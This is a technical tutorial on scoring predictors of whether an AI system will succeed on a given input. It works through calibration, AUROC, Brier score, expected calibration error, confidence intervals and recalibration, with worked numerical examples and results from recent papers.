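# Scoring predictions of whether an AI system will succeed on a given input: calibration, discrimination and selective risk

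## What a success predictor is and which decisions it serves

A success predictor estimates the probability that an AI system will handle a particular input correctly. The system is a model or agent, such as a language model that answers questions or an agent that edits files and runs tests to fix a software bug. The input is one task instance, such as a medical question or a bug report. After the system runs, a grader (an answer key, a test suite or a person) checks the outcome and records a success label, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

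Some researchers call such a predictor an "assessor". *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the term for a model that learns from a system's graded test results to predict how the system will behave on a new problem, and proposed that every deployed system come with its own assessor. The idea of a machine that abstains when it is likely to err is much older. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman.

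An average success rate does not show which inputs a system will succeed on. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same expected performance, 62.5 percent. One system's results depend in a simple way on how winding the road is, another's depend on how foggy it is, and two systems show no simple pattern. A passenger can plan around winding roads or fog, but knows little beyond the average about the two systems with no simple pattern.

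Language models usually generate their output by random sampling, so the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The success probability of an input is the chance of success over repeated runs, and a success label is the result of a single run. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) estimated success probabilities by running small models 50 times on each problem and a larger, more expensive one 5 times. Most evaluations have only one label per input. A failure after a prediction of 0.7 therefore does not prove the prediction was bad, and an evaluator can only judge a predictor over many inputs.

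An operator usually acts on a prediction by setting a threshold $t$. If the predicted probability $\hat p(x)$ of success on input $x$ is at least $t$, the operator accepts the input and lets the system handle it. Otherwise the operator rejects it, by withholding it from the system or passing it to a person or another system. If the system has already answered, rejection means that nobody acts on the answer without a further check. Coverage is the share of inputs that the operator accepts. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the predictor is any good, also lowers the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

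### Predictions before and after the output

Some predictors work before the system has produced any output. They use either the input text alone or a model's activations, its internal numerical state while processing the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers on those activations) to predict success on mathematics and coding problems, and the probes did substantially better than predictions from question length or word frequencies. The activations can also come from a model other than the system itself. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) uses the activations of one small model, which processes the prompt without generating anything, to predict how several other models would perform.

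Other predictors run only after the model has answered. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares several of these: the average log-probability the model gave to the words it wrote, the model's stated confidence, its reply when asked whether its proposed answer is correct, and the verdict of a separate model call. Other methods sample several answers to the same input and measure how much they agree.

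A prediction made before the system runs can avoid a run that would have failed, and it works as a filter in front of any system, but it cannot take the system's particular answer into account. Hendrickx and colleagues add that a rejector which shares no information with the system is usually useful only for catching inputs far from the training data. An assessor avoids much of this limitation because it is trained on the system's own graded successes and failures. This is why PredictaBoard, a benchmark for pairs of systems and assessors, can forbid any use of the system's output and still be a meaningful test.

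A success predictor is scored the same way whether it makes its prediction from the prompt, a partial run or a finished answer. The standard measures need two things per example, a confidence score and a judgment of correctness (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). A comparison between two predictors should still state when each made its prediction, because a predictor with access to the answer has more information.

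### The decisions

Routing means choosing, for each input, which of several systems should handle it, usually because one is cheap and another is stronger. Milios and Pal choose the system $m$ with the largest value of

$$V\,\hat p_m(x) - \hat c_m(x),$$

where $\hat p_m(x)$ is the predicted probability that system $m$ succeeds on the input, $\hat c_m(x)$ is its predicted cost, and $V$ is what a correct answer is worth. Suppose a cheap system has a predicted success of 0.80 at a cost of 1 cent, and a strong one 0.95 at 4 cents. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, the cheap system wins by 7 cents to 5.5. If it is worth 50 cents, the strong one wins by 43.5 to 39. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) subtracts a weighted cost from the predicted probability instead, which comes to the same rule with the weight in the place of $1/V$.

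Routing can save a lot of money. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Milios and Pal's router reached 90 percent of the accuracy of deepseek-v4-flash, a strong model, at 49 percent of the cost of always calling it. On the MATH benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues' router matched the best single model in its pool at up to 70 percent lower cost. A routing mistake wastes money or produces one wrong answer, which is tolerable in many applications.

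Where a wrong answer does damage, the operator may prefer no answer at all. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a rule that rejects an input when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a safety limit. In one of its examples, a provider predicts from a prompt whether the model's reply would violate a safety policy, and refuses the prompt if so. The label here records whether the reply was safe rather than whether it was correct, but the predictor's task has the same form. Rejecting inputs also saves computation. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) cites earlier work in which a small model's predictions made it possible to reject almost half of the inputs that much larger models would fail on, before running those models.

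The same decision arises after the system produces an output, when software could act on an answer with no human review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* picks a threshold on a validation sample and reports the accuracy of the answers above it. This does not guarantee the error rate on later answers, a limitation noted in the paper.

Rejected inputs often go to a person. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows how ranking answers well by confidence can help that reviewer. The model answered 1,218 test prompts and made 89 errors, a rate of 7.31 percent. Its 975 most confident answers contained 25 errors, a rate of 2.56 percent, and its top 427 contained none. A reviewer who checked only the other 243 answers would have found 64 of the 89 errors, about one for every four answers read. The paper gives no confidence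 intervals for these results, so the absence of errors in the top 427 is not evidence of a zero error rate. *HARISSA* (2026) reports a similar effect on medical exam questions, where deferring 8.7 percent of them to a person removed 32 percent of the wrong answers, nearly four times what deferring the same share at random would have removed.

Rejecting an input helps only if the model or person who receives it does better on it. When the evidence-inference model passed its least confident 10 percent of prompts to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B-it, combined accuracy rose from 0.9269 to 0.9335. When it passed on half of them, accuracy fell to 0.8768, because the larger model was weaker on this task, scoring 0.8752 on its own. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on agents in companies, treats human review as part of what an evaluation has to measure. It also distinguishes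 between an agent escalating a case to a reviewer and an agent concluding that the evidence is indeterminate. That conclusion gets a success label of 1 when it is correct.

The last decision is whether to stop a run in progress. A coding agent can run up a large bill before tests show that it has failed. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor that reads an agent's three most recent actions and their results at the fifth step and every third step after that. It ends the run if its failure score reaches a threshold, set so that at most 5 percent of successful calibration runs would have been stopped. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the monitor let 99.0 percent of one agent's successful runs finish and lowered the cost per retained solution by 4.5 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark, it lowered that cost by 24.2 percent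 but let only 72.2 percent of successful runs finish. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the value of the lost solutions, which cost per retained solution does not include.

A second attempt can recover some of the successes lost by stopping runs early. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) with a monitor that aimed to stop no more than 5 percent of successful runs. They then raised that limit to 25 percent, restarted each stopped run and made the old run's code edits available to the new one. The share of issues that the agent resolved rose from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, compared with 66.8 percent when they restarted runs without the edits. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops runs early to make benchmarking cheaper, so it also halts a run once success is sufficiently certain.

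Predictions about a task are easily confused with predictions about a run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that knowing a task is hard helps to decide where to allocate computation, while stopping a run requires evidence that it is going worse than another run of the same task would. In their replays under a fixed token budget, allocating computation by task difficulty beat policies that could only abort runs. The savings in *StopLoss* are consistent with this result, because Liang and colleagues had one run per task for each agent, and in such data a monitor can save money just by recognising hard tasks.

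### The main measures

Five terms cover most of what an evaluator needs to report about a predictor.

- Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates, so that about 80 percent of the inputs with a prediction of 0.8 succeed.
- Discrimination is the predictor's ability to give successes higher scores than failures.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and success label; lower is better.
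- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn success gets a higher score than a randomly drawn failure, ties counting half.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted inputs at a given threshold.

AUROC measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, and 0.5 is chance. All five measures are distinct from the system's accuracy, which can move in the opposite direction. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the AUROC of their linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

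### Ten inputs

Suppose a predictor scores ten inputs in advance, and the system then runs once on each.

| Input | Predicted probability | Success label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Six of the ten runs succeeded, so the base rate, the system's average success rate on the test set, is 0.6. The mean prediction is 0.61. The predictor is decent but makes some bad mistakes. It ranked the failure on input 3 above four successes, and it gave input 8, which succeeded, a 0.40 probability of success.

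A predictor that outputs 0.6 for all ten inputs is calibrated here, because the system succeeded on exactly 60 percent of them. But it is useless for choosing among inputs. Any threshold up to 0.6 accepts all ten and any higher threshold rejects all ten, and a router that relied on this predictor would have no basis for treating input 1 differently from input 10.

Halving every prediction in the table does the opposite kind of damage. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the inputs, which stays the same. But the probabilities are now far too low, with a mean of 0.305 for a system that succeeds 60 percent of the time. An operator who accepts every input with a prediction of 0.5 or higher would have accepted seven inputs before and now accepts none. Halving the threshold too brings back the same seven, so a threshold chosen on data with the halved scores would work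 just as well as the original. Changing a threshold doesn't help a router, which compares predictions between systems. If a second system costs the same and has a sound prediction of 0.50 on input 5, the router should choose the first system, at 0.70, but the halved prediction of 0.35 makes it choose the second.

Selective risk alone can also mislead, because accepting only inputs 1 and 2 gives no errors but rejects the other eight. The Brier score penalizes both wrong probabilities and poor separation, but it can still favor the predictor that is less useful for choosing inputs. On these ten inputs, the halved predictions get a worse Brier score than the constant 0.6 (about 0.28 against 0.24), although only the halved predictions could help someone decide which inputs to accept.

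## Building the test set: success labels, data splits and sample size

A predictor's score depends on the test set as well as on the predictor. Before computing it, an evaluator has to decide what counts as success, which inputs the predictor may learn from, and how many failures the test needs.

### Choosing the target

The simplest target is the success label from a single run, which suits an operator who has to accept or reject one particular answer.

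The success probability suits decisions about the input itself, such as which system should handle it. Estimating this probability well takes many runs. If the true probability is 0.6, the observed share of successes has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/5} \approx 0.22$ with 5 runs and about 0.07 with 50.

When graders score answers on a scale, the evaluator has to choose the lowest score that counts as success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had two language models grade each answer from 1 (surely incorrect) to 5 (surely correct), and counted grades below 3 as failures. A stricter cutoff would lower the base rate of success and change the event being predicted.

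The definition of success can matter even when grading is simple. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The model solved 58 when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled four answers per problem, the most common answer was correct on 62 problems, and at least one of the four was correct on 79. These definitions of success have different base rates, so a predictor built for one may be badly calibrated for another.

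Two targets can give opposite labels for the same example. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked language models to judge whether programs were correct, then tried to predict both whether each program was correct and whether the model's verdict was. When a model rightly rejects a faulty program, the label is 0 for the program and 1 for the verdict.

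### Separating the data

The evaluator needs three separate sets of inputs: one to train the predictor, one to recalibrate it (adjust its probabilities to match observed success rates) and choose a threshold, and one for the final test. Nobody should use the third set to make any choice about the predictor. If the evaluator picks the best of twenty thresholds on the test inputs, that threshold will have done well partly by luck, and its error rate will probably be higher in use. Any guarantee on the error rate of accepted inputs also depends on keeping the second set out of training.

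Kaliaperumal chose the prompt, sampling settings and model size on 16 development problems, froze them, and ran the 100 test problems once. But he designed the predictor of the model's success only after seeing the test results. He scored the predictor with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and predicts each part with a predictor trained on the other four. Each prediction was therefore for a problem the predictor had not been trained on, but its design could still reflect what he had seen in the test results. He calls his finding exploratory for this reason.

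Random splitting isn't enough when some inputs are closely related. Suppose an agent runs ten times on each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator divides the 1,000 runs at random. Almost every test task will also have runs in the training set, so a predictor can score well by memorising which tasks the agent usually solves, which doesn't help on new tasks. The same problem arises with paraphrases of one question, versions of a problem that differ only in their numbers, and questions about the same passage. Evaluators can avoid this by grouping related inputs first and then assigning whole groups to training, recalibration or testing. Campos and colleagues had the same programming problems in Python, C++ and Java, and split the problems once for all three languages so that no problem could appear in training in one language and in testing in another.

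### New inputs, new tasks and new benchmarks

After keeping duplicates apart, you still have to decide how different the test inputs should be from the training inputs. In work that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. The figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

The assessor works from ratings of a question's demands rather than directly from its words. GPT-4o rates the question from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the amount of work involved. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is low for multiple-choice questions. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then learns from these 19 numbers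 and a system's graded results to predict whether that system will succeed.

Zhou and colleagues gave 15 language models 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They compared the assessor with two others that work from the question's text. One was a random forest that used GloVe embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), averaged over the question. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model that they trained further to predict success. They tested all three on new questions by ten-fold cross-validation, then again after withholding whole tasks or benchmarks from training.

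The table gives averages over the 15 systems, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates over bins of predictions, so lower is better.

| Test data | Demand ratings: AUROC / ECE | Word embeddings: AUROC / ECE | Fine-tuned LLaMA: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
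| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The demand ratings and the fine-tuned LLaMA discriminate equally well on new inputs. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings are clearly better, and the word embeddings do slightly worse than chance. For GPT-4o, the embedding assessor's AUROC fell from 0.852 on new inputs to 0.398 on new benchmarks, so a random failure outscored a random success about 60 percent of the time. Testing only on new inputs would not have revealed this drop.

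Averages over systems also hide large differences. When the test moved from new inputs to new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1. The ECE for o1 was still only 0.015, so the predicted probabilities remained about right on average while the ranking got much worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to the 20 benchmarks, which cover only some combinations of demands and contain few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

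The split also affects which features appear useful. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the assessor with only six of the 19 ratings. This lowered the average AUROC by 0.028 on new inputs but by only 0.005 on new benchmarks, so most of what the other 13 ratings added did not carry over. An assessor with just three ratings, for how unusual, how long and how guessable a question is, reached 0.742 on new inputs and 0.644 on new benchmarks. Much of the apparent ability to predict success can therefore come from how benchmarks are put together.

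Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12 percent of the questions from this test set because the two graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. This probably made prediction easier. It made the labels more accurate, and wrong labels limit the score any predictor can reach, but an operator can't drop hard-to-grade questions in the same way. The filter used only GPT-4o's answers, which may also have helped GPT-4o come out as the most predictable of the 15 systems.

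An operator should choose a test that resembles the intended use. Results on new inputs are relevant to a company that will keep receiving the same kinds of customer question, but results on new benchmarks are a better guide for a general assistant, whose users bring unfamiliar tasks. Even a predictor that does well on new benchmarks may fail on other tasks, since Campos and colleagues found that no predictor of verdict correctness transferred reliably even between two coding benchmarks.

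### Why the number of failures limits precision

AUROC compares successes with failures, so a test set with few failures gives an imprecise AUROC however many successes it has. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave an approximate standard error that needs only the AUROC and the two counts. With $A$ for the AUROC, $n_s$ for the number of successes and $n_f$ for the number of failures, it is

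$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_s-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_f-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_s\, n_f}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random successes both outscore one random failure, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random success outscores two random failures.

A system that is 95 percent accurate on a test set of 1,000 inputs has 950 successes and 50 failures. If the predictor's AUROC is 0.75, the standard error is about 0.029, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.81. The next table covers other counts at the same AUROC.

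| Successes | Failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 0.029 |
| 1,900 | 50 | 0.028 |
| 950 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.015 |

Doubling the number of failures reduces the error by about a quarter, while doubling the number of successes barely reduces it. Evaluators therefore need more inputs to find enough failures when a system is more accurate. Adding harder inputs produces failures faster, but it also changes the base rate and the mix of inputs, so the results no longer reflect ordinary use.

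The 0.029 is uncertain because the expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, and because the result depends on which outcome is counted as $n_s$. If the evaluator instead ranks inputs by their probability of failure, the two counts swap and the formula gives 0.041, although the AUROC is still 0.75. It is safer to plan for the larger figure.

An evaluator who has the individual scores can use DeLong's method, which works from the actual ranking and doesn't assume a shape for the score distributions. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* compared the two methods on forty sets of results from a program that predicts which molecules bind to a protein. The methods agreed closely, and the two largest disagreements came from sets with only 8 and 16 binding molecules.

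Small test sets give imprecise estimates. Kaliaperumal's predictor had an AUROC of 0.833 on 100 problems with 38 failures. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.040 to 0.045, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.91. That interval doesn't account for the fact that he designed the predictor after seeing the results.

### Comparing two predictors

Two predictors tested on the same inputs tend to do well or badly together, because both benefit if the sample happens to contain many easy cases. A paired comparison takes this into account. If the two scores have standard errors $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ and correlation $r$, the standard error of their difference is

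$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

Suppose two predictors have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.029. If they were scored on separate sets of inputs, the standard error of the difference is 0.041, and the gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. If they were scored on the same inputs and the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.022, and the gap is more than twice that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis where practicable for comparing language models' average scores. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for the same kind of correlation when comparing AUROCs.

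The calculation is simple for the Brier score because each input has its own squared error. The evaluator subtracts one predictor's squared error from the other's on every input, then takes the mean and standard error of those differences. On the ten inputs in the previous section, the original predictor beats a constant prediction of 0.6 by 0.067, with a standard error also of 0.067. Ten inputs are far too few to show that the predictor is better than a constant.

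AUROC has no value for a single input, so the usual tool is the paired bootstrap:

1. Draw as many inputs as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both predictors' AUROCs on the drawn inputs and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

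If the range excludes zero, chance in the choice of inputs probably doesn't explain the gap. The same procedure works for the Brier score, ECE or selective risk. Evaluators who compare many predictors should correct for the number of comparisons, since some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction across every pair.

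### Repeated runs and other clusters

These methods are inaccurate when the test set contains several runs of the same task, because runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a test set has 100 tasks with ten runs each, and all ten runs of a task end the same way. The 1,000 labels then contain no more information than 100 labels, one per task. If half the tasks succeed, the standard error of the success rate is 0.05, but the usual formula for 1,000 independent labels gives 0.016.

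Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this. The evaluator subtracts the mean score from each run's score and adds up these deviations within each task. With $D_c$ for the total of task $c$ and $n$ for the number of runs, the formula comes, in all but very small tests, to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

In the example, the mean score is 0.5, so each task's total is 5 or −5, and the square of either is 25. The 100 squares add up to 2,500, whose square root is 50, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the correct 0.05. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that, unlike models that assume the same correlation in every cluster, this formula remains valid when some groups of questions are much more repetitive than others.

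For AUROC, the evaluator changes the first step of the bootstrap to draw whole tasks, each with all of its runs. The Hanley-McNeil formula has no such adjustment. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions, and several runs of one task create the same problem. Understating uncertainty seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

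The unit to resample depends on the claim. Claims about new benchmarks require resampling benchmarks, so the relevant sample size in Zhou and colleagues' hardest test is 20 benchmarks rather than 16,108 questions. With a fixed budget of runs, running many tasks once each is usually better than running a few tasks many times, unless the goal is to estimate each task's own success probability.

### What to report

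A reader can judge a predictor's score only with some facts about the test. An evaluator should report:

- The exact version of the system. Zhou and colleagues identify the release of GPT-4o they used, because a later release under the same name may fail on different inputs.
- The prompt and sampling settings, including the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing words), the output limit and the reasoning effort. As Lugoloobi and colleagues' results showed, a change in reasoning effort alone can alter both a system's success rate and a probe's AUROC.
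- The target and the grader, with the number of runs per input, the cut on any graded score, the inputs removed and the result of any check on the grades. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 grades by hand and found 98 percent of them correct.
- The split: what was new about the test inputs, how the evaluator grouped related ones, and which data served for recalibration and for choosing the threshold.
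- The base rate and the number of failures, separately for each task or benchmark if the score pools several.
- A confidence interval for each score and for each difference between predictors, with the unit of resampling.

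## Checking calibration: whether predicted probabilities match success rates

The usual way to check calibration is to group inputs with similar predicted probabilities into bins and compare each bin's mean prediction with its observed success rate. The bins are necessary because most predictors output a slightly different number for every input, so too few inputs share the same prediction to measure a success rate for each one.

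### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed success rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated predictor's points lie close to the diagonal. The predictor was overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal, where the system succeeded less often than predicted, and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it.

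Each point also needs an interval, because a success rate from a few inputs is imprecise. Suppose a bin has 50 inputs with a mean prediction of 0.80, and 36 of them succeed. The observed rate is 0.72, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.84, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 500 inputs and the same rate, the interval would run from about 0.68 to 0.76, and the predictor would be clearly overconfident in that bin.

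The picture also depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose letting the data choose the bins, on the assumption that the true success rate never falls as the prediction rises. Their method sorts the inputs by prediction and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed success rate goes down instead of up. On the ten inputs from the first section, this produces four groups:

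| Predictions in the group | Successes | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.50 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.90, 0.95 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

Two kinds of band can show uncertainty for the whole diagram. For a consistency band, the evaluator assumes that every predicted probability is correct, simulates success labels from these probabilities many times, and shades the area around the diagonal where most of the simulated curves fall. An observed curve that leaves this band is evidence of miscalibration. A confidence band surrounds the observed curve and shows which true success rates are compatible with the data. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2022) builds a confidence band from exact binomial limits. This method assumes independent cases, so an evaluator with several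 runs per task should resample whole tasks.

### Expected calibration error

ECE reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ inputs in $B$ bins, let $n_b$ be the number of inputs in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ their mean prediction and $\bar y_b$ their observed success rate. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\right|.$$

This is the calculation for the ten inputs with five bins of equal width. Each bin includes its lower edge.

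| Bin | Inputs | Mean prediction | Success rate | 95% interval | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0–0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0–0.98 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01–0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 2 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.16–1 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.8–1 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.19–0.99 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.17. The same predictions and labels give an ECE of 0.05 with two bins split at 0.5, 0.01 with a single bin, and 0.34 with ten bins of one input each, so an ECE means little unless the evaluator reports the binning. All five intervals include their bin's mean prediction, so these ten inputs can't show whether the predictor is miscalibrated.

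Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. It is 0.35 with the five bins and 0.07 with the two. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, suggests it for safety-critical uses, where the worst case matters, but notes that it is very sensitive to bin placement when the test set is small. In the example, the maximum comes from two inputs.

Equal-count binning places the edges so that every bin has the same number of inputs, which avoids nearly empty bins. In this example, five bins of two inputs give an ECE of 0.20, and two bins of five inputs give 0.03. But a bin can become very wide where predictions are sparse. If a predictor assigns most inputs a probability above 0.9, a single bin may cover the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8.

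ECE can also be small when failures are rare, even if the predictor greatly underestimates how often they occur. Suppose a predictor gives 0.999 to a large group of inputs, and 99 percent of them succeed. The gap is only 0.009, but failures are ten times as common as predicted. When each failure is dangerous, an operator should also compare the predicted and observed failure rates as a ratio.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

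Even a perfectly calibrated predictor will have some gap in every bin by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If a bin has 20 inputs that each succeed with probability 0.8, its observed success rate will be off by about 0.07 on average, compared with about 0.007 for a bin of 2,000.

ECE can be too high on small samples, even for a perfectly calibrated model. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated such a model with scores like those of a real image classifier. On samples of 200 examples, ECE with 15 equal-width bins was consistently large. They found less bias with equal-count bins. ECE can also be too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide bin cancel out, and more data doesn't fix that. The best number of bins therefore grows with the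 sample size.

One result is that evaluators can't fairly compare an ECE from 300 inputs with one from 30,000. Several alternatives reduce the problem.

A debiased estimate subtracts the part of each gap that chance would be expected to produce. This is easiest to write for squared gaps:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar y_b-\bar p_b)^2 - \frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

In the 50-input bin above, the squared gap is $0.08^2 = 0.0064$ and the correction is $0.72 \times 0.28/49 \approx 0.0041$. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0023, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.05 instead of 0.08. The total can be slightly negative when a predictor is well calibrated. Roelofs and colleagues also propose a "sweep", which increases the number of equal-count bins as long as the success rate keeps rising from bin to bin. In their simulations, the debiased estimate was better for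 perfectly calibrated models and the sweep was better for miscalibrated ones. According to Lane, an evaluator using either method needs at least 500 inputs to reliably detect a calibration error of 10 percent, and 10,000 to detect one of 2 percent.

Smooth or kernel calibration errors don't use bins. They estimate the success rate at each prediction by averaging the outcomes of inputs with similar predictions, giving the closest the most weight. A tiny change in one prediction therefore can't make the score jump by moving an input into another bin. The evaluator still has to choose how wide a range of predictions to average over, although one version, which Lane describes as smooth ECE, sets the width automatically.

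Calibration intercept and slope show what kind of error a predictor makes. The evaluator fits the equation

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(\hat p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

by logistic regression. A calibrated predictor has $a=0$ and $b=1$. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is positive, the system succeeds more often than predicted throughout. A slope between 0 and 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, for example, inputs with a prediction of 0.9 succeed 75 percent of the time, and inputs with a prediction of 0.1 succeed 25 percent of the time. Two parameters need far less data than a curve with many bins, but they miss errors that don't follow this shape.

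### Recalibration

An evaluator who finds a predictor miscalibrated can often repair it by fitting a function that turns each old prediction into a better one.

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression of the success labels on the predictor's score and uses the fitted success rates as the new predictions. If the score is the logit of a probability, this is the intercept-and-slope equation again. Platt scaling also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as a rating from 1 to 10.

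**Temperature scaling** divides the logit by a single number $T$. A temperature above 1 moves predictions toward 0.5, so with $T=2$ a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A prediction of 0.5 never changes, and no other prediction can cross 0.5. If a predictor gives 0.8 to inputs that succeed 30 percent of the time, temperature scaling can only lower the prediction toward 0.5, while Platt scaling can lower it to 0.3.

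**Isotonic regression** groups predictions using the merging procedure from the reliability diagram, then replaces each prediction with its group's success rate. In the example above, 0.85 would become 0.75 and 0.30 would become 0. The result depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving them all would not change it. The method can therefore correct almost any error that preserves the order of the inputs.

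Platt scaling keeps the ranking of inputs if its slope is positive. Temperature scaling always keeps it when applied to the success prediction itself. When applied to a language model's probabilities over several possible answers, temperature scaling keeps each question's top answer but can change which questions look most certain. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two inputs, but it can give them the same prediction, as it does for input 3, where the system failed, and three inputs where it succeeded. Recalibration therefore matters for a router but adds little for an operator who can move the threshold, as the halved predictions showed.

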